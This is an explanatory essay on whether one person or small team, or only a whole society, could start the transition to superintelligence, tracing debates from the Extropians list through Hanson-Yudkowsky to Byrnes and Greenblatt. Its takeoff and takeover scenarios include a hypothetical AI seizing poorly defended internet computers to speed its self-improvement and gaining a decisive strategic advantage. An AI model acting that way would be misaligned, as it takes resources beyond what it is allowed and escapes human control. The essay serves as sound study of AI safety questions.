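# Whether a small team could become superintelligent alone, or only as part of a larger group

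## What the question asks and where it came from

A superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. None exists yet. People who expect one have long disagreed about how the first would arise, especially about how many people it would take. One person or a handful might become superintelligent alone. A whole society might do so together over years, with so many contributors that nobody could say who began it. Or a closed group might agree to become superintelligent at the same moment, so that no member gets ahead of the rest.

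The dispute took shape between 1996 and 2000 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum where technological optimists discussed life extension, nanotechnology and becoming more than human. Here, "the transition" means the move from human-level to superintelligent capability, by any route. "The initiating team" means the people whose work starts the transition, which can range from one person to an entire research community.

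### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also posted to the list. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly every area, from doing original science to showing wisdom and handling social situations. It could be a computer, a network of computers or a dish of cultured brain tissue. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they manage things that no individual can, he did not consider them intellects. He pointed out that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Without this exclusion, a large enough organisation would already count, and the people who say that only a group can become superintelligent would be right by definition.

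Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later let groups back in, on strict terms. It describes three forms, which a reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a copy of a human brain running on a computer at ten thousand times biological speed. The copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times biological speed, it would do roughly a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

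A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general fields vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today. No existing organisation meets this definition. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest. A company can design every part of a smartphone because the work can be divided into tasks that individual people can do, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute.

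A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks thoughts that humans in practice cannot. The same article gives a human example of this gap. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein did invent. That is a guess about history, and the distance between Einstein and a colleague is much smaller than the one Bostrom has in mind.

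Bostrom expected each form to be able to produce the others in time, so a team that gained only speed could use it to work on the rest. But speed alone may not get very far. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs more deeply. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. Bostrom (1998) adopted the weak and strong labels in an FAQ on superintelligence for the Extropians list, but cautioned that the line between them may not be clear-cut.

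Dan Clemmensen, the list member who argued hardest for a lone initiator, set a lower threshold than Bostrom. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) described the decisive event as the appearance of an entity modestly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He defined intelligence as "technical creativity", excluding wisdom and social skills. An engineer's mind that could improve its own software would therefore meet his threshold, but it might well not meet Bostrom's.

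### Vinge's four routes

Vinge's 1993 paper, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, gave the list its starting point. Vinge borrowed the central mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine smarter than any human could design a still smarter one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and named four ways it could come about:

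- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer becomes so intimate that the user reasonably counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better hardware, which was improving steadily. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

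Most people who imagined superhuman minds pictured an AI project. Vinge wanted them to take other routes as seriously, and used the name "intelligence amplification" for making existing people more capable. The term now covers tools, interfaces, drugs, genes and implants. Vinge thought this approach was very likely easier than building AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Vinge estimated that even in 1993, a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

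The routes differ in how many people they need. A network that becomes superintelligent together with its users cannot be the work of a small team in the ordinary sense, because the users are part of the resulting mind. A better interface could start with a single user. An AI project might produce a mind with no human part, however many people built it. A biological treatment might go to one patient or to millions. So the route a person favours often decides part of their answer before they consider any argument about teams.

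Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, means copying a person's brain in enough detail to run that mind on a computer. Vinge's list has no separate entry for it, but it became central to the mailing-list debate.

### Becoming one and building one

"A small team could become superintelligent" can mean that the members become superintelligent themselves, or that they stay as they are and build a superintelligent machine. Bostrom observed in his FAQ that transhumanists, who favour using technology to exceed human limits, tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, either by gradually augmenting their brains or by uploading. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, then also on the list, wanted to build a self-improving AI. A contributor who signed as den Otter thought this was suicidally reckless. In *Re: IA vs. AI*, den Otter (1999) wrote that it would be better to work on uploading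 and then upload everyone in the project simultaneously.

An answer for one reading may not hold for the other, because the obstacles differ. In a September 1998 exchange preserved in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky guessed that each round of neurological enhancement would take at least a decade, since it has to start in infancy to have a real effect. Software, by contrast, is easy to edit and copy. On those assumptions, a small team might build a superintelligence but have no hope of becoming one. Clemmensen started from a different obstacle and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Nobody knew how to program goal-setting and pattern recognition, so he expected a person supplying those abilities while working with a computer to reach superintelligence before any pure AI.

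The two approaches also leave the team in different positions. A team that builds a superintelligence remains at the human level, and the system's aims may differ from the team's. People who enhance themselves keep their own motives, at least at first, but this may reassure them more than it reassures others. In the same 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky said that humans deserved even less trust than AIs.

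Yudkowsky did not accept that the difference went very deep. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a post of March 2000, Yudkowsky described humans and AIs as points on one continuum of cognitive designs, and argued that if a human could serve den Otter's purpose, then someone could also build an AI to serve it. That may be right, but it concerns what a finished mind would do, not how many people or years it would take to produce a mind of either sort. Some cases also combine becoming superintelligent with building a superintelligence. Clemmensen's favoured candidate was one human and one computer acting as a single mind, and Clemmensen allowed that this mind might later choose to drop its human component, leaving only the machine.

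### The grid of May 1998

The clearest statement of the disagreement came from a four-day email exchange. On 6 May 1998, in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) admitted to having picked one of many possible scenarios without saying so. The scenarios differed in how many people initiate the transition, how fast it happens, and how many superhuman minds exist afterwards. Clemmensen still gave a large probability to a single human initiator and almost none to an AI with no human part, but now considered a workgroup at a lab possible too, and added an internet mailing list with a smiley.

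Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied on 8 May with the case for a broad and slower transition. The next day Clemmensen presented the two views together under the names "spike" and "swell".

| Variable | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the initiating team | One human, or at most a few | A large part of the research community, perhaps all of society |
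| Length of the transition | Days or weeks | "Historically rapid", perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One, which may contain humans who seem to act for themselves | Probably many |

Sandberg called this "a good summary" and agreed with Clemmensen that the root of the difference was whether one discovery in intelligence amplification lets its users quickly make the next. The entries were less precise than they look in a table. Clemmensen had put a question mark after the decade, and Sandberg had written only "a few years" in a post of 8 May. Sandberg was also not committed to an outcome with many separate minds, and in the reply left open the possibility of "borganisms", the list's word for group minds, in which several minds link so closely that they act as a single agent.

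Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, immediately objected to the names. He had published a book called *The Spike* the year before, using the word as a catchy synonym for Vinge's Singularity in general. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) protested that nobody can see from here whether the Singularity is swelling or jutting straight up. Clemmensen apologised and offered to go back to "phase change". This report keeps the labels because they are still handy, and always uses "spike" in Clemmensen's narrow sense.

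Both men were talking mainly about people amplified by computers. The modern argument for a small team is nearly always about AI, a case Clemmensen gave a near-zero probability. Arguments for or against the 1998 spike therefore don't necessarily apply to AI.

Three variables also allow many more combinations than two. For example, a small team might need ten years, or a large community might finish in weeks once it had the last missing piece. A few people might also start a transition that produces several superintelligences, as a group that uploads together would aim to do. Sandberg's later review, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, kept two of the variables. A singularity may be local, when the capability of one entity or small group takes off, or global, when the whole economy changes, and either can be fast or slow. Local and global takeoff have since become the common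 terms.

### Who could, who would and who ought to

Much of the argument on the list, and since, runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Who could start the transition depends on technology and resources, specifically how hard the problems are, how much equipment they require, and how much solving one helps with the next.

Who would be carried along depends on what happens after the start, and the size of the initiating team does not determine it. Clemmensen's lone initiator might produce a mind that took in any number of uploaded humans. That mind might equally decline to permit "the continued existence of humans in any form", a possibility Clemmensen noted without much alarm. A larger starting group would not guarantee wide inclusion either. Sandberg expected a movement of more than a few thousand people, which is large for a project but tiny beside a population of billions,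 and added that from a distance it might well look as if a small fraction of humanity had transcended almost immediately.

Who should be included, and who has the right to decide, are ethical questions. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be the safer path, until an informal reviewer of his paper pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Clemmensen conceded in a 1996 paper that the first human collaborators might have an elitist, racist or fascist agenda, and that the new mind might do "something weird" until it outgrew them, but thought it futile to delay in the hope of designing a good mind. The same worry is current again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main challenges, separately from a takeover by the AI itself.

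These questions are easy to confuse. Whether five people could become superintelligent without everyone else is separate from whether it would be just for them to do so, and an answer to one is not evidence about the other.

### From the mailing lists to 2026

Clemmensen finished *Paths to the Singularity* in April 1996, and in May predicted a singularity within a decade. When Clemmensen later claimed to be the most radical believer because of that prediction, Yudkowsky (1997) disagreed in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*. The grid appeared in May 1998. That year the economist Robin Hanson also organised a symposium on Vinge's idea. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, 34 people received invitations and 13 sent comments; Vinge answered the comments, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Den Otter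 and Yudkowsky argued on and off from that month until at least March 2000.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length in 2008, by then almost entirely in terms of AI. Yudkowsky defended a local takeoff and Hanson a global one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

The question has come back as AI systems have begun to do AI research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the underlying premise that self-improving agents will quickly leave humans far behind, arguing that it rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author replied to such criticism in a paper that was half philosophy and half data, announced in the forum post *Rebooting the singularity*. In January 2026, four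 veterans of the old list, including Sandberg and Yudkowsky, met online to debate AI futures again (Mindplex, *An extropian festival*, 2026).

This history produced four positions. Two of them, the spike and the swell, are forecasts. The other two, the contract group and the universal agreement, are proposals, though each depends on a forecast about what a small group could do if nobody stopped it.

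- The spike: one person or a small team starts the transition and completes it before anyone else can catch up.
- The swell: capability rises across a whole research community or society, because no small group has the breadth of knowledge to do it alone.
- The contract group, which den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, proposed for people who trust no one: a closed group pools its brains and money, and its members make the transition at the same moment.
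- The universal agreement: nobody makes the transition until humanity as a whole has agreed to it and settled the terms.

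## The case that one person or a small team could do it alone

Defenders of the spike differ on what kind of mind it would produce. Clemmensen imagined a person working with a computer, so whoever started the transition would be part of the resulting mind. Yudkowsky and, more recently, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argue that a few people could build a superintelligent machine while staying at the human level themselves.

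### One person and a computer

Clemmensen set out the idea in 1996 and restated it in May 1998. Taken together, the two texts give this argument:

1. People and computers are good at different things, so a person and a computer working closely together can be more technically creative than any person alone.
2. Building such a partnership requires better software. It does not require a breakthrough in understanding the mind.
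3. The gain is general, so it carries over to whatever problem the pair takes up next.
4. The pair can therefore work on whatever limits it most. Removing that limit makes the pair more capable, and the next limit becomes easier to remove.
5. The pair can remove the early limits quickly, by rewriting software and acquiring more computers.
6. So one person could start the process, and the pair would be far ahead of everyone else within days or weeks.

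In Clemmensen's 1996 paper, the human sets goals, recognises patterns and makes decisions. The computer stores and retrieves information, does the calculations and searches for correlations by brute force. It presents its results as a moving picture, because human vision can take in a great deal at once. His models were two video games, the flight simulator *Fury 3* and the maze game *Doom*. The person answers with a joystick and a microphone, which Clemmensen thought could convey decisions as fast as anyone can make them. He believed the hardware of the time was probably good enough, but there was no software that could turn a technical problem into a picture for a person to steer through.

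He also gave a timetable. The pair first rewrites its own software until it makes the best possible use of every computer it can reach, probably all those on the internet. It may use performance-monitoring tools to find the parts worth speeding up. This stage takes a few hours at most. Next the pair buys control of suitable companies and orders new machine tools and more computers. A planner with only human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this. The pair then builds nanotechnological assemblers, machines that can make other machines with atomic precision. Clemmensen thought prediction became impossible at that point.

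The second premise made this route look better to him than the others. Collaboration software is useful at every stage, so people can develop it gradually and use it immediately, while AI research seemed to him almost entirely academic, with major gaps still to fill. He didn't see how genetic engineering could work quickly, and he thought brain implants relied on an unproven assumption that the brain has untapped potential.

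The argument depends heavily on order, as the 1998 restatement made clear. The partnership has to become more intelligent "without first solving other hard problems" in the fields that bear on intelligence. It can solve those once it is smarter. Sandberg accepted this summary but singled out the third premise as doubtful. He expected most techniques to improve particular skills, even if people could apply the same method to many skills in turn. If hardware were holding the pair back and the solution lay in nanotechnology, they would have to learn a new field. It might be quicker to give the technique to people who already know nanotechnology, but then the team would no longer be small.

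Sandberg added that a tool might become so personal that its user couldn't easily hand it to someone else. His point was that this would make the technique harder to spread. But it would also help a lone initiator keep a lead, so it weakens the case for a spike less than his first point does.

The human also limits how fast the pair can improve. The computer can get faster with every round, but one person still has to set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions at the speed of human thought. That person can make rather few decisions in a growth phase lasting a few hours. The pair could hand these jobs over to software, but the human was included because nobody knew how to write software that could do them. So the hard problem that the second premise was supposed to avoid comes back early in the process.

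One team tried something close to this. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his group showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. When Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed the case in 2008, Hanson pointed out that the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without ever becoming radically productive even at making tools. Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak, because the group's output did not make the group more capable quickly enough. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world. But his project is the closest thing to a test of Clemmensen's scheme, and either explanation of how it ended counts against the idea that one person with a joystick could succeed.

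### "Only once"

Clemmensen himself raised the historical objection that movable type, the computer and the graphical interface all amplified human intelligence without causing a spike. He conceded that history supports the swell, but answered on behalf of the spike's supporters that history cannot be a guide, because a spike can happen only once. Sandberg agreed that the case for a spike assumes no technique this powerful has existed before.

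Until the first spike happens, history will contain none, whether or not one is coming. Clemmensen also had a reason to treat the earlier inventions as different in kind. His 1996 paper described printing and the computer as thresholds after which progress sped up, and it predicted a threshold that would produce further thresholds in rapid succession, whereas printing presses don't design better printing presses.

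But this reply makes the theory mostly untestable. If past tools don't count against it because they weren't powerful enough, supporters can say the same of every future tool that makes people more capable without causing a spike. No number of failures could then lower anyone's confidence, and only a spike could settle the matter. Supporters who dismiss the historical record this way also can't use it as evidence for the theory.

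Yudkowsky later made a similar point to Hanson, who held that people should test their theories on familiar cases before applying them to remote ones. In a comment in the book of their debate, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have dealt with the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas they could test beforehand. Hanson granted that some possible observers may well have lacked enough evidence to do a decent job. So unprecedented events do happen, and careful people can miss them, but that doesn't help us choose among the unprecedented events people have predicted.

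A supporter can make the claim more testable by checking its premises separately. For example, researchers could measure now whether a tool that makes people better at designing interfaces also makes them better at designing networks. Clemmensen's own version is also more open to refutation than the "only once" reply suggests. If 1996 hardware was good enough and no conceptual breakthrough was needed, then thirty years of much faster computers, with programmers constantly improving their own tools, should have given a small team a good opportunity. The software may have been harder to write than he thought, but then some hard problems did have to be solved first, as Sandberg had said.

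### The brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky took the human out of the loop. In 1998 he wrote that a self-improving "seed" AI could start out far less capable than a human, and that the final runaway could take a fraction of a second. By 2008 he was defending a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours. The fuller argument of that year goes roughly like this:

1. People think with brains that they cannot redesign. An AI could redesign the machinery it thinks with.
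2. It does not have to match humans before it starts. It can make up for poorer ideas by trying them much faster.
3. Beyond some threshold, each improvement brings about more than enough further improvement to keep the process going, and nothing makes it stop near the human level.
4. Computers already offer large reserves of speed and processing power, which the AI could take up suddenly.
5. Its improvements are hard to transfer to other AIs and nearly impossible to transfer to people.
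6. So the first project across the threshold leaves everyone else behind within weeks or less.

Yudkowsky explained the first premise by imagining an AI given the task of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. For a human programmer this is an ordinary job, but the AI uses a memory algorithm itself, so it can install the better one and start its next job as a slightly better thinker. People have invented writing, science and professional specialisation, but they did so with the brains that natural selection gave them. Yudkowsky therefore refused to count farming or the scientific method as earlier cases of this kind of self-improvement.

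Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with a nuclear reactor. If each neutron in a pile of uranium leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies out. At 1.0006 it grows, and under the wrong conditions it can grow faster than anyone can react. The physics of each collision is the same in both cases. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would likewise either stall or improve explosively, and that steady progress between the two would need an improbably exact balance, though he did not believe anyone could calculate the actual trajectory.

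Yudkowsky used evidence from evolution to argue that progress would not stall near the human level. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and he saw no sign that the last steps towards it had been especially difficult. Yet the difference between chimpanzees and humans is enormous, and no number of chimpanzees could do a scientist's work. Yudkowsky admitted that this only "lightly suggests" a threshold for AI, since evolution and programmers work differently. It is also a single case. Because human brains got better without anyone redesigning them, the example is evidence about how much a better design can achieve, but it is weak evidence about how quickly a mind can find one.

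Under the fourth premise, a slow process could suddenly become fast. Yudkowsky described an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger pool of computers. So a small team would not need to own much hardware at the start.

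In a live debate with Hanson in June 2011, Yudkowsky used the phrase "brain in a box in a basement", someone else's joke that he said he had stolen because he loved it. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he uses it to describe a programming team, much like the small groups then trying to build general AI, that finds some deep new insights. The team combines them with what other scientists have published and works in private to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

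Yudkowsky had several reasons to think a small team could build superintelligence alone. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it repetitive, so the brain's design cannot be very complicated compared with a large commercial program. He guessed that AI was perhaps ten major insights away, which he said was an intuition. In 2008 he had also guessed, with "no real numbers behind it", that a desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability. If all that is right, a project needs a few very good researchers who don't have to show results every two years, and neither money nor staff is the bottleneck.

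#### Why the gains would stay in one project

Hanson objected more to "local" than to "fast", because he expected many parties to develop and trade the pieces of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that chess programs could use the same databases of games, but no AI program of the time could buy another's learned concepts and plug them in. If two copies of the same program each saw an apple for the first time, they would store what they learned in effectively different languages. Sharing source code changes would be harder still, because a change written for one design usually makes no sense in another. He argued that AIs clever enough to adapt each other's improvements could already do AI research, and that by then the takeoff would have begun.

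Secrecy would add to the effect. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky said that his organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

This part of the argument is weaker now that most language models share one basic design, the transformer, and researchers publish a great deal about how to improve it. Yudkowsky did allow for AIs that could trade improvements, but replied that they would still leave humans behind, because nobody can install new code in a biological brain. He may well be right, but a whole economy of AIs leaving humanity behind would be a global takeoff that ends badly for humans, rather than a small team becoming superintelligent alone.

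#### What deep learning did to the picture

Yudkowsky's version has one clear advantage over "only once", because he said in advance what would not happen. He predicted that a self-modifying AI would not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then get stuck. He also predicted that programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly through human level and some way beyond without it coming to understand its own workings and taking off. In a milder case, programmers with only partial insight would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI up to average human ability. Yudkowsky thought this less likely and accepted that it would count against him "to some degree".

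The milder case fairly describes much of what followed. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, has progressed largely by making the networks and the training runs bigger. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning in the 2010s had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for to Hanson. In another discussion late that year, he said the abilities of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 were some evidence for a view close to that of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff.

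He did not take this as a reason to expect a gentle transition. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than the part of his prediction he was surest of. He still held that a mind well above the level of John von Neumann, a mathematician often cited as an example of extreme human ability, could get the rest of the way to superintelligence. He left open how far larger training runs might take a system before it reached that point.

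That defence supports the claim that the transition would be fast much better than the claim that a small team could achieve it alone. If a system gains ability mainly because someone enlarges its training run, the advantage goes to whoever can afford the largest one, which puts a small team in a basement at a disadvantage. The two parts of "fast and local" were presented together in 2008, but the record since then gives a reason to judge them separately.

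### A different design

Byrnes accepts that language models take enormous resources and concludes that they are the wrong kind of AI. His essay *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) is the most thorough recent defence of the small team. He knows it is an unpopular position. By his estimate, more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. His argument has these steps:

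1. Language models will never become superintelligent, whatever their developers add to them.
2. The human brain uses a learning method that can do what they cannot, and this method is fairly simple.
3. An AI based on such a method would need very little computing power to train.
4. Most of the work lies in getting the new kind of AI to do anything impressive. From that point, superintelligence is only about 0–30 person-years of research away.
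5. Until then, hardly anyone outside the field will pay attention to it.
6. So a small group could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run.

Byrnes states the first premise without arguing for it. His test for general intelligence is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help, which no system could do when he wrote. He thought the world would find out quite soon whether language models could pass this test. That makes the premise unusually easy to refute, and the whole argument fails if they pass.

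For the second premise, Byrnes points to the cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building it have to fit into a small genome. Humans used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes infers that at least one very powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

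Byrnes thinks the simple core of intelligence may be taking people a while to find, even with so much money at stake, just as many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare but gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases. He expects language models to help with the search only in the way that search engines and programming tools do.

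Mindplex reported that some participants at the Extropian reunion in January 2026 instead described language models as the tools for building the next kind of AI. If they are right, the companies with the best models may also have a head start in building it.

#### Why so little work would remain

The case rests mainly on Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years. According to Byrnes, the forecast *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. His estimate is so much lower because brain-like AI learns differently from language models. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, so they become useful early and then face a ceiling near existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI has to work things out for itself, so he thinks any obstacle to superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work.

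He compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. Developers of a brain-like AI could then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

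Byrnes, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks self-improvement hardly matters here. An AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else, he argues, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

He expects that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train such a system from scratch. In practice, he thinks researchers would use about ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He does not defend the estimate in the essay.

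Byrnes's figure of 0–30 person-years also leaves out the work of getting a new design to the point of doing something impressive, which he says takes a lot of effort. The final team would build on decades of neuroscience and AI research. So he argues that a small team could finish the transition alone, but whether it could be said to have started it alone depends on how much of the earlier work one counts.

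#### What Byrnes thinks would follow

If all this is right, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Governments could do little to prevent this by monitoring the largest data centres, because training would not require one. The developers might not release any early version, since engineers' time would be better spent making it smarter. Superintelligence would then appear in a world much like the present one, with many unguarded opportunities to gain power. Byrnes sees no realistic way to prevent some AI from getting a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

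A group that was far ahead and kept its algorithms secret could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would give it months of extra time at best. Since he expects the new design in "probably 5 to 25 years", he wants the safety work done while the dangerous research still looks obscure. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful, because these researchers can present themselves as the campaigners' allies.

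#### The replies

Some readers found the essay convincing, and one commented that it added only one step to what they already knew. The most detailed disagreement came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who expects a weaker version of any new design to come first. In his view, early versions would be inefficient, so they would first be useful on very large computers, perhaps in combination with language models. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

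Greenblatt also denied that a simple idea must be quick to develop. He wrote that one could explain the core of a modern language model in about thirty pages, but that getting from there to current systems still took many years. He read the history of board games differently too, noting that chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. He estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one in Go would take 30 to 300 times as much computing.

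Byrnes replied that adding imitation to a brain-like AI would hinder it, because a language model learns to repeat puzzling statements that a person would question. His claim also wouldn't apply to a hybrid system that did no better than existing language models, since it covers only the step from doing what those models can't do to superintelligence. He compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level Go program. Greenblatt answered that this comparison implied language models would first do a large share of human work, and then a new design would overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That scenario is very different from a small team building superintelligence alone in a basement.

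Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. There might be twenty such parts, each hard to discover and each making an AI somewhat smarter. A third reader pointed out that researchers may not follow this gradual path, because people who copy a finished machine can add its parts in a different order. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and reproduces it piece by piece may get nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

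Others doubted the second premise. One commenter thought that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same type of thing, and that the important differences lie in other parts of the brain. If so, the next step might be an addition to language models, and the makers of those models would be well placed to build it.

Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. Under his strict definition, a team with less computing power than 32 high-end AI chips goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% covers only part of his claim. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research, but that jump could equally happen inside a large company.

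Greenblatt treated the massive investment in AI in recent years as evidence of about two to one against the basement view, because the slower view implied that such investment would come before superintelligence, while the basement view implied almost nothing about it. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the basement view would drop to about 33%, while someone who began at 95% would still be above 90%.

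## The case that capability grows only across a whole society

People who think capability grows only across a whole society usually agree that minds far beyond the human level are possible, but they doubt that one person or team could reach that level well before everyone else. They think most of what looks like individual ability comes from using tools and knowledge that other people made, so a small group can't become much more capable until many other groups advance too.

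### Nobody can build a car alone

Sandberg argued this in May 1998 using the example of a car. No single person can build one from scratch, because the work requires mining, refining, metalworking, aerodynamics, chemistry, electronics and semiconductor design. Thousands of people who each know a small part of the work can build one without trouble. He expected superintelligence to draw on a similar range of fields, including software, interface design, hardware, economics, psychology, neuroscience, nanotechnology "and Turing knows what else".

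A rich team could hire an expert in each field, but Sandberg thought this would not be enough. He wanted whole communities testing different solutions in parallel. Unlike a team with one neuroscientist, a community can succeed even if most of its members fail, which matters when nobody knows which of many untried approaches will work.

He also expected the bottleneck to keep moving. Suppose a person and a computer become much better at designing software. Soon the software is good enough, and the interface between person and computer limits further progress. The next advance then has to come from interface specialists, and the one after that perhaps from people who build hardware, so each discovery would be most useful to specialists elsewhere.

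Such a swell could still be very fast by historical standards. Sandberg thought it would take a few years because new hardware takes time to build, and people make serious mistakes and sleep a third of their lives. He still held this view in February 2001, when list members were inventing names for one another's beliefs and he defined "Sandbergism" as belief in a swell.

Some of this applies better to enhanced people than to AI. Software can run without rest, and a language model that has learned the textbooks of every field on Sandberg's list is a broader generalist than anyone a 1998 team could have hired. But it can't replace thousands of laboratories, and chip factories still take years to build. So the car argument is much stronger if the transition needs new hardware than if it needs only better software.

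### A fast mind in a slow world

In a comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium on Vinge, Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, imagined that someone had already built a superhuman mind, one that was human-like but ran very fast. It would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything, it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than itself. More expected it to work mostly at their pace.

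He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world. He expected millions of them working together to bring impressively fast progress but no sudden break, "a Surge, not a Singularity". As evidence, he cited the decades in which businesses used computers before anyone could see much effect on productivity, because companies first had to reorganise their work around them.

More also doubted that human-level AI would quickly make itself much smarter. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made humans any smarter. One AI might think faster than one researcher, but a community of researchers can make up for this by dividing the work. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

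The first of these arguments is more about influence than intelligence. If a team built a machine that outperformed every human at nearly every mental task, the team would have produced a superintelligence alone, even if the machine then had to wait ten years for other people's factories. More also made an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots, where physical changes need not be slow. Clemmensen expected his human–computer pair to build the nanotechnology within weeks, so the two men disagreed partly about which technology would come first.

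Some kinds of research also don't depend on a slow outside world. A program can check a mathematical proof or test code without anyone's cooperation, and a self-improving AI would need to work on code most of all.

### Many small improvements

Hanson's argument for a global takeoff rests on how innovation usually happens. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the opposite case, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's team in a basement. Hanson thinks it is unlikely, for reasons that he has given in several places:

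1. Intelligence consists of many tools, most of which help with only some tasks.
2. Tools improve mainly through a great many small innovations. Large ones are rare.
3. Any one project therefore comes up with only a small share of the improvements it needs.
4. It can buy, copy or trade for the rest, and so can its rivals.
5. A project that cuts itself off loses more than it gains from secrecy, and a project that trades finds it hard to stay far ahead.
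6. So capability rises across the whole economy, possibly very fast.

On the first two steps, Hanson says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he expects intelligence to improve through many small changes, as living things and industries do. Academic subjects, by contrast, can often be reduced to a few simple principles. He thinks human evolution followed the same pattern of small changes, with several modest improvements to the brain giving people language and culture. Yudkowsky instead took the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a sign of how much a better design can do.

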